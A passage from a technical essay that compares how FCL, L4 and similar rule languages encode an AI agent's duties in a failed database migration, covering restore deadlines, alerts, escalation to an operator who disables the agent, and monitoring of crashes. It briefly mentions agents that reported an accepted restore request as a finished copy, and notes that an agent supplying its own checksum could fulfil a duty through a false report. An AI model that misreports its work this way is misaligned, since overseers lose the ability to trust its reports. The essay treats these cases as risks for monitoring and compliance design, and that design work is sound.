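    RAND
    (PARTY  Agent
     MUST   `restore the snapshot`
     WITHIN 30
     HENCE  FULFILLED
     LEST   BREACH BY Agent BECAUSE "snapshot never restored")
```

With a clock reading at 10:56, the agent now has until 11:26 to restore the database. It does so at 11:20, which is in time, and the recovery duty is fulfilled only then. The policy gives no second deadline, so the drafter made up the 30 minutes. L4 accepts a duty without a WITHIN clause, as in Legalese's example of a court that must decide an appeal but has no time limit. But an agent with such a duty could leave the database broken forever without a breach.

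Restating the duty raises the question of who may perform it, because the engineer will probably restore the database personally after the alert. That would discharge the agent's duty in FCL, where the tests check only whether "restored" is in the state, but not in L4, where an action by another party does not match. Under L4, the agent would still owe a restoration that is no longer needed, and would be in breach at 11:27 for not performing it. To avoid this, the drafter could have the monitor report that the database is restored, whoever did the work, and let that report end the duty.

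The engineer might also order the agent not to touch the database, which would conflict with its duty to restore it. In FCL, the modeller can give the engineer's order priority. Watt and colleagues describe a semantics without priorities, in which a MUST and a SHANT for the same action can be active together, so the agent would violate one of them whatever it did.

FCL and L4 also differ when the agent acts early. Suppose the agent notices at 10:45 that the snapshot is damaged and alerts the engineer at once, as the company would want. In FCL, "alerted" stays in the state, so the alert counts when the duty comes into force at 10:55, even though the duty is non-preemptive. In L4, the program skips the alert because at 10:45 it is waiting for a restoration, so the agent has to send a second alert after 10:55. Using ROR to make the alert an alternative to the restoration would not help, because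 the agent could then send the alert and never attempt the restoration.

### When the duty passes to a person

At the last link, the bearer of the obligation changes from software to a human operator. Every L4 rule names its party, so the change needs no special treatment. FCL records the bearer in a subscript, but Governatori's definitions of violation and repair use only an obligation's content, not its bearer.

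This affects the verdict. Governatori describes a compensation as a set of penalties or sanctions imposed on the violator, which make amends when fulfilled. The alert fits this description if the company accepts a prompt handover to an engineer in place of a timely restoration. Disabling the agent is a contrary-to-duty obligation that prevents further damage. It is not a compensation, because the operator has violated nothing and disabling the agent neither repairs the database nor makes up for the missing alert.

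Suppose that in the third timeline the operator disables the agent at 11:05. The agent has restored nothing and alerted nobody. Under the recursive definition of repair, the operator's act repairs the missed alert, which in turn repairs the missed restoration, so the trace is weakly compliant. Under the stricter definition it is not compliant, which is the better verdict. The modeller can also get that verdict by ending the chain at the alert and adding a separate rule:

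[OANPNP]<sub>agent</sub> alerted, ¬alerted ⇒ [OANPNP]<sub>operator</sub> disabled

The operator then has the same duty as before, but performing it does not repair any violation. The modeller must not apply the merging rule afterwards, because that would put the operator's duty back at the end of the chain.

L4's final verdicts don't show the agent's part in the failure. If the operator acts in time, the recovery ends as FULFILLED. If not, it ends as BREACH BY Operator, even though the agent missed two deadlines first, because the verdict names only the last party to miss a deadline. The drafter can mention the agent in the reason after BECAUSE. Legalese recommends writing a reason because reviewers and other programs read it.

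That person may not know about the duty. The operator has ten minutes from 11:00, but the only message the policy requires after a failure is the alert, which the agent did not send and which was meant for someone else. The escalation chain in Legalese's tutorial avoids this problem. A regulator issues a warning, and the subject then has 30 days to comply. If the subject does not, the regulator may impose a fine, which starts a 14-day period, and later a suspension, which starts a 60-day one. Each of the subject's duties therefore begins with an act directed at the subject. The loan agreement that Watt and colleagues encode works similarly. After a missed repayment, the lender may notify the borrower, who then gets a second chance to pay.

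The migration policy needs such a step as well:

```
`the operator's duty` MEANS
    PARTY  Monitor
    MUST   `call the operator`
    WITHIN 1
    HENCE
        PARTY  Operator
        MUST   `disable the agent`
        WITHIN 10
        HENCE  FULFILLED
        LEST   BREACH BY Operator BECAUSE "agent not disabled after call"
    LEST   BREACH BY Monitor BECAUSE "operator not called"
```

FCL can make "operator called" a condition of the operator's duty and give the monitor a duty to call. The ten minutes then start with the call. If nobody calls, the monitor is in breach, and in practice whoever runs it is responsible.

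Disabling the agent also prevents it from removing its credential, so an operator who follows the policy causes the agent to violate the credential rule at noon. The credential stays active, and no clause requires a person to remove it. If the company defines "disable" to include revoking the credential, the agent's duty is fulfilled under FCL, but under L4 the agent is still in breach because someone else removed the credential.

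The company needs a way to end the agent's duty and create one for the operator. Watt and colleagues met the same problem in their loan agreement. Once the lender can demand the whole outstanding amount, the earlier rules about instalments no longer matter and should end, but Watt and colleagues could not add this to their semantics and left it for future work. In the current version of L4, the drafter would have to make the monitor report that the agent is disabled, and write that outcome into the credential rule. FCL can terminate an obligation, and Symboleo's powers are designed for this purpose.

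### A bearer that cannot act

In the third timeline, the agent has crashed, so it can neither restore the database by 10:55 nor send the alert by 11:00. Twenty minutes pass before the policy requires a person to do anything. Both languages record the agent's violations, since a missed deadline counts as a violation whatever the reason. That record is useful for an audit, but it doesn't get the database restored.

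If the monitor can distinguish a crash from an ordinary failure, the policy should skip the duties that the crashed agent cannot perform. In a Legalese pattern for this, a regulator must suspend the violator immediately after a critical violation, while a minor one leads to a warning first. For the migration, the drafter can add Crashed to the possible results and have it lead directly to the call to the operator. In FCL, the drafter needs one rule with the condition "crashed" that gives the monitor the duty to call, and another that stops the ordinary recovery chain from applying.

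Both languages derive the duty to restore only if the log contains the failure. If the agent had to report its own failure, a crash would go unrecorded, and the first violation in the log would be the credential at noon. The log also has to show time passing, because L4 needs clock readings and Regorous recomputes the obligations only when an event arrives. A monitor separate from the agent therefore has to record both the failure and the time. The company could also require the agent to send a signal every minute, so that a crash would show up as a missed deadline within about a minute, provided the clock keeps running.

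Stipula and AgenticRei handle silence better because they have their own timers. In AgenticRei, the permission to start the migration could carry the duties to tell the owner and remove the credential. The ObligationManager would register both duties at 10:00 and escalate them on time even if the agent had crashed. It could do the same for the duty to restore the database only if something registered that duty after the failure. The escalation could also alert the engineer automatically, which is safer than relying on an agent that has just failed to restore a database to send the alert.

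### What counts as "failed" and "restored"

Checking compliance also requires defining what counts as a failure or a restoration, which the timelines so far have treated as plain facts. Suppose in the first timeline the agent sends the restore command at 10:50 and the server accepts it, but copying the data takes until 10:57. If "restored" means the server has accepted the command, the agent is strongly compliant. If it means the database matches the snapshot, the agent violates its duty at 10:55 and owes an alert by 11:00. The choice matters because Orzechowski and colleagues found agents that took an accepted request as proof of a completed copy.

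No language makes this choice for the modeller. Governatori notes that FCL is neutral about what its statements represent, which can be tasks or facts about the world, so "restored" could mean either. The modeller can add a rule that defines the word:

checksum matches, test query succeeds ⇒ restored

A checksum is a short number computed from data, and it almost certainly changes if the data differ. In L4, the restore action can include the checksum, and a PROVIDED condition can require it to equal the snapshot's. Both languages can state a test, but another program has to perform it. If the agent supplies the checksum, it can fulfil the duty with a false report.

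"Failed" also needs a definition. An error message is an easy case, but a migration can also hang at 60% without an error or finish with rows missing. Without a rule such as "no progress for ten minutes counts as a failure", an agent whose migration hangs never owes a restoration.

The time of failure can be just as unclear. If the error occurs at 10:40 and the monitor detects it at 10:44, the agent has until 10:55 or 10:59, depending on which time counts as the failure. Counting from 10:44 is fairer to an agent that learns of the failure from the monitor, while counting from 10:40 protects the owner from a slow monitor. L4 can use either time, since the recorded event includes a time. But L4 reads events in order, so if the program has already processed the clock reading for 10:43, it cannot just add a failure dated 10:40. It has to evaluate the recovery rule again from 10:00 with the corrected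 list of events.
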